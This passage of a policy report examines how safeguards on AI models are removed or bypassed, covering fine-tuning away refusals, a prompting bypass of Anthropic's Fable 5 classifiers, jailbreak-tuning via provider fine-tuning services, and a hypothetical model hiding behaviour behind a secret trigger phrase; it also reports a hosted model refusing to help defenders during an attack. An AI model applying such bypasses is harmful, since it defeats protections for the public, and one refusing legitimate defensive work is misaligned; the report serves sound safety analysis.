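The smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, got about 55% right, so at the same compliance rates its gap would be about 0.50. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy at any size. The gap widened with size in both model families the team tested, because refusals blocked access to more knowledge in the larger models.

With their safeguards in place, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05, regardless of size. A developer who tested only those versions would have concluded that the 405-billion-parameter model was about as harmless as a model one four-hundredth its size.

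The accuracy figures understate how much more the large model knows. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25% right by guessing. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, a score of 55% means it knows about 40% of the answers, and a score of 85% means it knows about 80%.

Other weaknesses are harder to correct. The multiple-choice questions are harmless enough to publish, and a model may do worse on dangerous ones. If so, the measure overstates the danger. The researchers would have preferred to compare a model's answers to realistic dangerous requests with experts' answers, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could help attackers. Choosing the right answer from four options is also much easier than guiding a beginner through a laboratory procedure.

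### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. They removed the model's refusals and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had skilled staff, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. That budget is several hundred thousand times what it cost to remove the safeguards from Llama 3 70B.

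OpenAI judges such results against a capability level it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches this level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already placed its hosted model o3 below that level, so o3 was the main comparison.

The modified gpt-oss scored lower than a version of o3 without refusals on three of the four in-house biology tests, and one point higher on the fourth. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average. The modified gpt-oss did better than the estimated expert level on long written questions about biological threats, but worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. That weakness is somewhat reassuring, since a novice working in a laboratory is likely to need help when something goes wrong.

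For cybersecurity, the team tested the models on contests in which players break into deliberately flawed programs, and on simulated networks that require a chain of steps. The extra training hardly improved the results. Every version of gpt-oss did worse than o3 in the contests, and no model, including o3, got through a simulated network without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused any of these tasks, so its safety training provided no protection on them for an attacker to remove.

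The researchers also tested whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. But gpt-oss clearly outscored the other open-weight models on a new test built from unpublished laboratory protocols, even before the extra training.

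OpenAI concluded that the release would add little risk, and released the model. The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but its researchers acknowledged the study's limits. They had trained on fairly small datasets and given the model only basic tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have got stronger results. They also warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level.

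### How far open models trail closed ones

OpenAI's reassurance about gpt-oss depended on the model being no more capable than o3, and open models have since improved. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability, on which gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6. The margins of error for Kimi K2.6 and o3 overlap, but an open model had probably overtaken o3 within nine months of OpenAI's study. The 2025 result therefore can't be used to show that Kimi K2.6 is safe, though the higher score doesn't prove that it is dangerous, because the index does not specifically measure skill in biology or hacking.

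In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months. Since January 2026 the average has been four months. Both figures leave out models that outsiders cannot test. For example, Epoch AI lists an unreleased Google DeepMind system without a score. If companies have stronger models that they use only internally, the real gap is longer.

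More recent estimates vary by model and subject. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated on 3 December 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that the best open-weight model in that field, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind the closed models.

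Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that benchmarks also become outdated, so a single set of tests cannot fairly compare models from different years. They judge open models partly by the work they can do, and consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

The lag between hosted and open models is a rough measure of how long a hosted model's external safeguards can control the use of a new skill. Once an open model has the skill, anyone can use it without a provider.

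### Marginal risk and the benefits of openness

A model with dangerous knowledge may add little risk if people can get the same help elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) therefore proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, which is how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or existing technology such as web search.

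*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step framework for assessing the risk that open models add. An analyst specifies the threat, then establishes how much risk and how much protection exist without open models. The analyst next gathers evidence of how much risk the open weights add and assesses how hard it would be to defend against that added risk. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties.

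A fraudster can use a stripped model to write convincing emails, but fraudsters could already write such emails themselves, and they still have to get past spam filters and persuade somebody to pay. The model might help them make fewer spelling mistakes and send many more messages, so an analyst would need evidence of how much this increases losses. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven commonly cited kinds of misuse and found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several of them. They expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

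An assessment of a release also has to count the benefits of open weights. They increase competition, speed up innovation and distribute power more widely. If every capable model ran on a few companies' machines, those companies, and the governments with authority over them, could decide who may use AI and for what. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and a security team can search its own code for flaws without a provider's filter misclassifying the work as an attack. Safety research benefits too, since the experiments behind *TamperBench* and the safety gap required weights that the researchers could change.

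Developers can't offer the benefits of an adaptable model without also letting people remove its safeguards, so the practical choice is whether to release a given model at all. Marginal risk is a sensible basis for that choice, but it can mislead when the baseline includes earlier open models.

Because nobody can recall an open model, each release permanently raises the baseline for the next one. If each release adds only 5% to the existing risk, the risk more than doubles after 15 releases (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08), even though the developer can truthfully describe each increase as small. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the frog in slowly heating water and recommends deciding first how much total risk is tolerable. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning, although they relied partly on marginal risk in assessing gpt-oss.

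### Attackers and cheap open models in late 2026

On 24 November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers paired software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to hosted ones. The software let AI agents look for weaknesses and try to exploit them with little human direction. Some victims suffered outages, and others lost control of their systems.

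The NCSC did not think AI had given typical attackers new abilities. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency believed none of the weaknesses were new and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect because the software made so many attempts, though the agency warned that future versions might be harder to detect.

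This evidence partly supports the marginal-risk position, since the attackers were doing things that skilled people could already do. But attacks that take less work can cause more harm without being more sophisticated, because attackers can try more targets. At a 2% success rate, attackers who try 1,000 targets break into 20, and if automation lets them try 10,000, they break into 200.

The NCSC did not separate open models from resold access, so its account does not show how much of the rise would have happened without open weights, or how many attackers used models with their safeguards removed. Some attackers did not need to remove safeguards. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that attackers used older open models with weak safeguards, and that when a model refused, they could start a new session and try again. CyberScoop also describes an attack on a healthcare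 organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave only basic instructions and the AI agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

The NCSC's reassurance also applies only to known weaknesses. A week later, on 1 December, the agency described "a significant step up in cyber capability". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, which contained no planted flaw. If both were closed models and open ones stay six to seven months behind, anyone may be able to download a model with similar skills by summer 2027.

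### Protections at the point of harm

A model stripped of its safeguards may find a vulnerability in a computer system, but it can't exploit that vulnerability once the system's owner has fixed it. For many kinds of misuse, defenders can therefore protect what the attacker needs next, such as a vulnerable target or a physical material, without having to control the model.

#### Software patching

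A software patch, an update that repairs a flaw, can be copied as easily as a model stripped of its safeguards, so one team can write a patch that millions of people install. A patch also has an important advantage over a refusal in a downloaded model, because the person the refusal is supposed to stop controls the model. The patch is on a computer whose owner wants to keep the patch in place, so an attacker would normally have to break in by another route before removing it.

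Patching requires somebody to install each update on each machine, and new flaws keep turning up. As with the phosphate in Flint's water, the owner loses the protection by neglecting the upkeep. A company that promptly updates 99.5% of its 2,000 machines still leaves ten exposed, and AI agents are good at searching exhaustively. Attackers can also learn from a published patch what to look for on machines that don't have it yet.

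AI has greatly increased the work of patching software. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Rushed updates can also cause problems, and CyberScoop reports that widespread patching appears to have contributed to recent outages in the United States. The NCSC still wants organisations to install urgent patches within hours.

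Defenders may eventually automate much of this work, but they have to be more careful than attackers. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a target, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment with its live systems. In September, an NCSC official argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

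Old equipment is the hardest to protect because its maker may no longer issue updates, so the owner may have to replace it. The slow turnover of physical capital keeps filters on trucks, but it also keeps vulnerable computers in factories. Disconnecting such a machine from the internet can be a more lasting solution, because a remote attacker then needs some other way to reach it, however many new flaws a model finds.

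#### DNA synthesis screening

A model that can explain biology still can't supply biological material. Researchers who need a particular piece of DNA often order it from a company that makes it chemically. Before filling an order, the company can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily. This screening works equally well whether the customer got the idea from a textbook, a hosted model or a model with its safeguards removed.

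Screening has some of the advantages that helped governments enforce the ban on CFCs. Making DNA takes specialised equipment, the companies can be located, and inspectors can place test orders to see which companies screen them. But a company can stop screening at no cost, and doing so saves money and may attract customers. The protection is therefore only as durable as the expected penalty for stopping, as it was with the foam makers, and there is no penalty when screening is voluntary. One careless supplier could serve buyers whom all the others had turned away.

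Machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory could weaken screening further, because no outside company sees the order. Manufacturers can build screening into the machines, but that protection would depend partly on software the owner controls, as emissions controls do on a diesel truck. Suppliers also have to update their lists of dangerous sequences, especially if AI makes new ones easier to design. Screening is still likely to last longer than a downloaded model's refusals, because getting past one supplier does not disable the checks at any other.

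#### Harms with no later barrier

Some misuse requires no physical materials and no vulnerable computer system. Someone who uses an image model with its safeguards removed to make sexual pictures of a classmate has what they want as soon as the model produces them. Courts can punish that person, and websites can refuse to host the pictures, but the classmate has no defense comparable to installing a software patch.

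## Chips and computing power as a point of control

Anyone can copy a model stripped of its safeguards for almost nothing, but running it requires chips that have to be made in a factory. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the supply chain for AI chips is highly concentrated. Governments had a similar advantage when they phased out CFCs, since they could monitor a few chemical companies instead of millions of refrigerator owners. Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want to build protections into the chips, where an attacker might have to defeat them one chip at a time.

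### Training, altering and running a model

How much chip controls can achieve depends on whether people want the chips to train, alter or run a model. The table compares these three uses for a model with 70 billion parameters. It uses the 6 × N × D estimate for training and fine-tuning, and two operations per parameter per token for running. The last column assumes a chip that completes 400 trillion operations a second, roughly what a leading data-centre chip of 2023 achieves in practice.

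| Use | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 500 years |
| Fine-tuning on one million tokens | 4.2 × 10^17 | 18 minutes |
| Writing a 1,000-token answer | 1.4 × 10^14 | Less than a second |

A real answer takes longer than this, because the chip spends most of its time fetching weights from memory.

A developer would need about 2,000 such chips to finish the training in three months, and the leading developers use far more. A cluster of that size draws megawatts of power, and building it requires a large order from one of a few suppliers. A government can therefore detect the cluster, require a license for it or block the sale of the chips.

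Removing a model's refusals takes less than half an hour on one chip. To prevent that, a government would have to control nearly every capable chip in the world, including those that people already own.

The number of chips needed to run a model depends on the scale of use. A criminal group that wants thousands of AI agents to search for software flaws at once needs many chips, so a shortage would limit the damage it could do. Someone who wants help planning a single attack needs very few chips.

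Controls on training can also reduce the danger from stripped models by delaying the models that people would strip. For example, American limits on chip exports may keep the open models of Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and Z.AI further behind the best hosted ones. But a developer that gets enough chips, legally or not, can publish whatever it trains, and limits on large clusters no longer protect a model's safeguards once it is published.

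### The hardware needed for Kimi K3

The largest open models are harder to run than the 70-billion-parameter model in the table. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes four bits, or half a byte, the weights fill

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 44 cards, or 88 at eight bits per parameter. The model also needs some working memory for each conversation, and the owner needs several computers to hold the cards. At $2,500 each, 44 cards would cost $110,000.

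Renting is much cheaper for occasional use. At four bits per parameter, the weights fit on 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Volkov's experiment on Llama 3 implies a rental price of about $3.30 per chip per hour, or about $60 an hour for all 18. The provider might check the customer's identity, though.

A patient user can also manage with far fewer chips. If the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the rest can stay in a server's ordinary memory or on a drive until they are needed. If a model of this size used 50 billion parameters per token, at four bits each, the computer would have to fetch 25 gigabytes for every token it produced.

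| Where the weights are | Data per second | Time for a 600-token answer | Time for one million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server memory | 400 gigabytes | 38 seconds | 17 hours |
| Solid-state drive | 7 gigabytes | 36 minutes | 41 days |

These are illustrative best cases, and real systems would be slower. A hacking agent may need millions of tokens to work through a network, so running its model from a drive would make it nearly useless. Hardware limits give the least protection against people who need only a few good answers, such as someone who has spent months planning an attack and can wait 36 minutes for advice.

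### What one gaming card can run

Much smaller models can also become as capable as today's large ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500, could run open models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

For example, OpenAI's hosted model o1 came out in December 2024 and scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. In July 2025 the South Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0 32B, which was small enough to run on the card and scored 74%. By then the best hosted model scored 87%, so EXAONE was still well behind the frontier.

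Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag may be somewhat longer in real work. The finding is also more than a year old. If the same lag still held in December 2026, a gaming card could run models about as capable as the best released between December 2025 and June 2026.

The need for 44 cards would then limit access to Kimi K3's abilities only until someone released a smaller model that matched it. A control on data-centre chips would delay misuse by people with ordinary computers, perhaps by about a year, but would not affect models that already fit on a gaming card.

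### How hardware-enabled mechanisms work

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into AI chips that reports or restricts how or where people use them. Similar functions are already common in other products. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of the iPhone, whose hardware keeps owners from installing unauthorised applications.

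#### Location verification

A location check uses the time that a signal takes to reach a chip and return:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from the right chip, and records how long the exchange took.
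4. The server calculates how far away the chip could be.

If s is the speed of the signal and t is the time for the round trip, the distance d cannot be more than

d = s × t / 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem further away. Slow networks have the same effect, so an honest owner may fail the check.

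Someone who extracted the secret key could have another device near the server answer in the chip's place. Disconnecting the chip from the network is simpler. The authorities would then know that a chip had gone missing and which customer had bought it, but the chip would still work. A location check can therefore expose smuggling and help to punish it, but stopping the chip from running requires another mechanism. The check also doesn't show which model the chip runs.

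#### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets someone check remotely what software a machine is running. When the machine starts, a protected part of the chip computes a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. The chip then signs the fingerprint with its secret key. The person checking compares the fingerprint with a list of trusted ones and can refuse to deal with a machine that fails the check. CNAS reports that Google uses this kind of method to verify that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

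The same method could in principle cover model weights, since a model stripped of its safeguards has a different fingerprint from the original. But attestation only produces evidence, which offers protection when the owner needs someone else's approval. For example, a cloud company's customer might require this evidence before sending it medical records. An attacker who runs a model at home doesn't need anyone's approval, so attestation would not stop them.

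#### Licences and limits on connections

CNAS also describes two mechanisms that restrict what a chip can do. One is offline licensing, in which a chip uses up a digital licence as it works, as a prepaid electricity meter uses up credit, and slows down or stops when the licence runs out. A smuggler who disconnected the chip would eventually need a new licence. The manufacturer can also require security updates at renewal, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

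The other mechanism limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to work together, so a limit of a few dozen would make such training very difficult. The limit would not affect someone fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on one chip.

#### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and Aarne propose a more general system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. It adds a guarantee processor to an AI chip, which monitors the chip's work and checks it against rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the equipment from physical tampering.

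In the version proposed for stronger guarantees, the guarantee processor sits on the path that data takes in and out of the chip, so it does not have to rely on the chip's reports of its own activity. Suppose a developer has promised to use no more than 10^25 operations to train any model. The guarantee processors on the developer's chips count the operations, exchange their totals over encrypted connections and issue a signed statement that the developer has stayed within the limit. Outsiders can check the statement without seeing the model or its training data. If the developer reaches the limit, the processors can block further training.

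One kind of enclosure shows evidence of tampering, which is enough when inspectors only want to verify what a developer has done. A promise about the future needs stronger protection because the developer might break it openly, so a second kind would permanently disable the chip before anyone could get around the rules.

A limit on operations is far better at controlling the training of a model than the removal of its safeguards. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a million tokens uses about one 24-millionth of the operations allowed in this example. A limit low enough to prevent such fine-tuning would also stop almost everything else people do with the chip.

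As with the diesel trucks, the durability of these mechanisms depends on the cheapest way to defeat them. If attackers have to open each chip's enclosure with laboratory equipment, defeating 1,000 chips costs roughly 1,000 times as much as defeating one. If they find a flaw in the chip's software, one person can publish the method for everyone to use. Petrie and Aarne require protection against attacks that need no physical access, because those can spread. CNAS cautions that existing commercial mechanisms would need much more protection against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip.

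### Chips that run only approved weights

A flexHEG system or a similar mechanism could in principle block stripped models directly. Before running a model, the chip would compute a fingerprint of the weights and stop if it was not on an approved list. This would provide a lasting safeguard that cannot be built into the weights file, at least on chips that had the mechanism.

Someone would have to decide what goes on the list. A chip manufacturer has the technical means but would be judging its customers' products. A government agency has more legitimacy within its own country, but few other countries would want it to choose their models. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a system could accept only updates approved by enough members of a group chosen in advance. The group might include several governments, which would have to agree on which models were safe.

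Legitimate fine-tuning makes the list much harder to maintain. A clinic that adapts a model to its own records creates new weights with a new fingerprint, and so does a student who repeats the training with slightly different settings. Automated tests would be faster than testing every version by hand, but an attacker could train a model to refuse every test request and comply only when a request contained a secret phrase.

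A lighter scheme would let registered developers approve their own versions with a digital signature. The authorities could trace a model stripped of its safeguards to the developer who signed it, and cancel that developer's signature. Developers would therefore risk a penalty for stripping a model, but everyone who fine-tunes one would have to identify themselves, including researchers who remove safeguards to study them.

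Approving the weights would not be enough, either. *TamperBench* included a kind of tampering that altered a model's internal activity while it ran, without changing the weights. Or an attacker could combine approved weights with a small file of changes, like the one in Volkov's experiment, which was under 100 megabytes. To prevent this, the chip would also have to run only approved programs. That might be tolerable on a machine that serves one chatbot, but scientists and programmers write new programs for these chips every day, and one of those programs could run a model disguised as an ordinary scientific calculation.

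### Turnover and older chips

A new mechanism protects only the chips that contain it. Suppose that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every year and that every new chip has the mechanism from now on. If today's capacity is 1, total capacity after n years is 2^n, and chips without the mechanism provide at most 1 of that. The share with the mechanism is therefore at least

1 − 1/2^n

This gives at least 50% after one year, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. The shares would be higher if some older chips had broken or gone out of use.

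So new equipment would spread much faster than new refrigerators or trucks usually do. But after two years, every chip that works today could still be working, without the mechanism. If there were five million such chips, someone who needed 18 to run Kimi K3 would have to get only about one in every 280,000.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers might need one to four years to add integrated hardware to all the leading chip designs. They expect older chips to remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation appears, so the whole change might take 3.7 to 7.9 years. This estimate assumes that capacity keeps growing at its recent pace, and the change would take longer if growth slowed.

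Those years are the relevant delay for training, because a developer with only old chips would fall behind competitors. They matter much less for altering or running a released model, because a chip too slow to train the best model of 2032 can still be used to remove the safeguards from a 2026 model and run it. Slow turnover would keep a stock of machines without the protection in use.

Manufacturers could move faster by changing existing chips. A third party might attach a guarantee processor to a server or replace its network component, though an attacker may find added parts easier to separate from the chip. Changing the firmware, the code that runs a chip's basic functions, would be quicker still. It could make some existing chips require a licence. But the change would rely on the limited protection those chips already have, and their owners would have no reason to install it voluntarily.

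### Chip smuggling and the Chip Security Act

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smuggling has shown that even large, expensive equipment is hard to control after a sale. CNAS describes a smuggler who used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 chips through a reseller. The smuggler first put the chips in a data centre in Malaysia to deceive inspectors, then later sent them to China. If each chip had 80 gigabytes of memory, the shipment could hold more than 130 copies of Kimi K3 at four bits per parameter.

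A larger case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in dispute, stopped selling to it in June 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that inspectors had the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some boxes. According to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after that.

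At the same hearing, Huang said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that Huang did not tell senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. Without that number, nobody outside the company can judge how many chips have evaded the controls.

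The Chip Security Act is meant to make such diversion easier to detect. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that eight House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025. According to Reuters, one of its sponsors, Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist, had earlier planned a bill that would also keep unlicensed chips from starting up.

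The Act is milder than that plan. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill's enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism on covered chips that are exported. The department could choose the mechanism, such as a signal-based location check, company attestations or periodic inspections.

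Rehman objects that periodic inspections give owners time to move chips before the inspectors arrive, and that a year is too long to wait. The objection to inspections is sound, since the Malaysian smuggler evaded them in much the same way. Repeated location checks would avoid this weakness, because chips that had been moved would soon either reply from too far away or stop replying.

#### The industry's objection

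The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm it.

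Other evidence supports Foster on the basic technology. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backs the bill, says working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also argues that the industry's condition is impossible to meet, because it requires proof at global scale before anyone deploys the technology at that scale. Still, a prototype run by cooperative users does not show how well location checks would work against smugglers, so the industry is right that part of the system remains untested.

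On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a similar requirement for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. They must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool with which customers can verify the identity and location of their chips. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's view that the programme is a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia announced the programme the day before Huang faced questions in the House. Because the programme is voluntary for Nvidia, the company could drop it more easily than a legal requirement.

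#### The bill's prospects and reach

In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support on 3 December for a set of bills to restrict chip sales to China. Congress had not yet settled the final text.

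The administration has also acted without Congress. McGuire reports that on 16 November it issued rules requiring a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rules also bar China from renting large amounts of computing power on chips it is not allowed to buy.

Even if the Act passes and works perfectly, it will do little directly about stripped models. It concerns exported chips, so it would not cover an attacker who used American chips inside the United States. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes a draft that excludes consumer hardware and leaves more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, for later study. The Act would mainly make it harder to assemble a large cluster of smuggled chips for training.

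### Surveillance and concentrated power

The Clipper chip is a well-known precedent for critics of hardware controls. The US National Security Agency developed this encryption device in the 1990s and presented it as a way to make communications more secure, but it had a built-in back door that let officials read private data. CNAS, which supports hardware-enabled mechanisms, cites the chip as an example of how badly such a mechanism can go wrong.

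A location check can show that a chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore without revealing its address or what it is doing. Checking weights and programs is far more intrusive, because the mechanism has to examine the user's work. Petrie and Aarne propose keeping that information on the machine and letting outsiders audit the design for back doors. This would reduce the danger of secret monitoring, but users would still have to trust that the chip in their server matched the published design.

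Openly restricting chips could do as much harm as secretly monitoring them. A government that can withhold licences can shut down a hospital's AI system, a foreign rival's research or an opposition group's computers. The draft that CSIS describes would prohibit features that disable a chip without due process, though courts and legislatures can later weaken such a rule. Criminals who stole the signing keys could cause the same damage.

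Sharing control among several parties would make abuse harder. If any three of five governments had to approve a change, no single one could act alone. But Petrie and Aarne note that an update could also change the rules for approving later updates. Three governments could therefore vote to exclude the other two. The hardware would enforce their decision on every chip owner, and a stronger enclosure would make it harder for owners to escape.

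Buyers who fear such control may look for chips without it. CNAS argues that broad American export restrictions already give foreign companies a reason to drop American suppliers, and a chip that the US government could switch off would give them another. If a competitor could supply comparable chips, the mechanism would gradually apply to a smaller share of the chips in use. Limiting it to location checks would give buyers less reason to switch suppliers, but location checks do not stop anyone from running a model whose safeguards have been removed.

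## Safeguards in hosted services and distribution platforms

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own machines needs no special chip to control how people use the model, because every request passes through its service. It can filter requests and answers, check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse, close accounts, and repair or withdraw the model. Film and music companies gained similar control over their products when they moved to streaming.

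### One model with two sets of safeguards

The American company Anthropic uses this control to offer one model in two versions. On 9 November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that apply and pass its checks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser ones so that security teams and biomedical researchers can do work that Fable would block.

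Fable's safeguards rely heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI models that read requests and answers and intervene when something looks dangerous. In Fable 5, the first version, flagged requests went to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. If Anthropic published the weights, anyone could download them and run the model without the classifiers, so the distinction between Fable and Mythos would disappear.

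Ordinary users seem to lose little outside the restricted subjects. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

Mythos customers give up some privacy in return for fewer restrictions. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to check for misuse. Some security customers already had agreements that Anthropic would store none of their data. They can keep those agreements until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors for misuse on the customer's own infrastructure. Until then, Anthropic relies more on its vetting of those customers.

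### The price of false alarms

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of innocent ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about 1% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

Anthropic accepted many false alarms when it launched Fable 5, because a classifier that also blocks borderline requests is harder to trick into allowing dangerous ones. By August 2026, it had cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

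In the example, an 85% cut in false alarms would mean about 8,500 fewer harmless requests were wrongly flagged. If the looser classifier caught 95% of harmful requests instead of 99%, five would get through instead of one. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm people could do with those five answers.

False alarms can also hurt defenders. When an attacker broke into Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, a hosted model refused to help the company respond, so staff turned to an open-weight model from Z.AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

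### A failure and its repair

On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers. Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When the US government learned of this, it ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to either model. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that night that the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality immediately, so it cut off access for everyone.

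The company then trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The bypass was probably minor, because Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including an open-weight one, could write the same demonstration. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to such bypasses.

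Still, Anthropic had to make the repair only once, and every Fable user then got the repaired version, including anyone who knew the trick. If Anthropic had published the weights, those people could have kept using an unrepaired copy.

Services that let customers fine-tune a hosted model can fail more seriously. In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), Murphy, Bowen and colleagues got past the checks on training data at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and used the companies' fine-tuning services to remove their models' safeguards. The models then gave detailed answers to requests they had previously refused. Here too the provider can respond by rejecting suspicious training data, testing each altered model before the customer can use it, or closing the service. Closing the service is the safest option, but legitimate customers would lose it too.

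### Claude and biological weapons research

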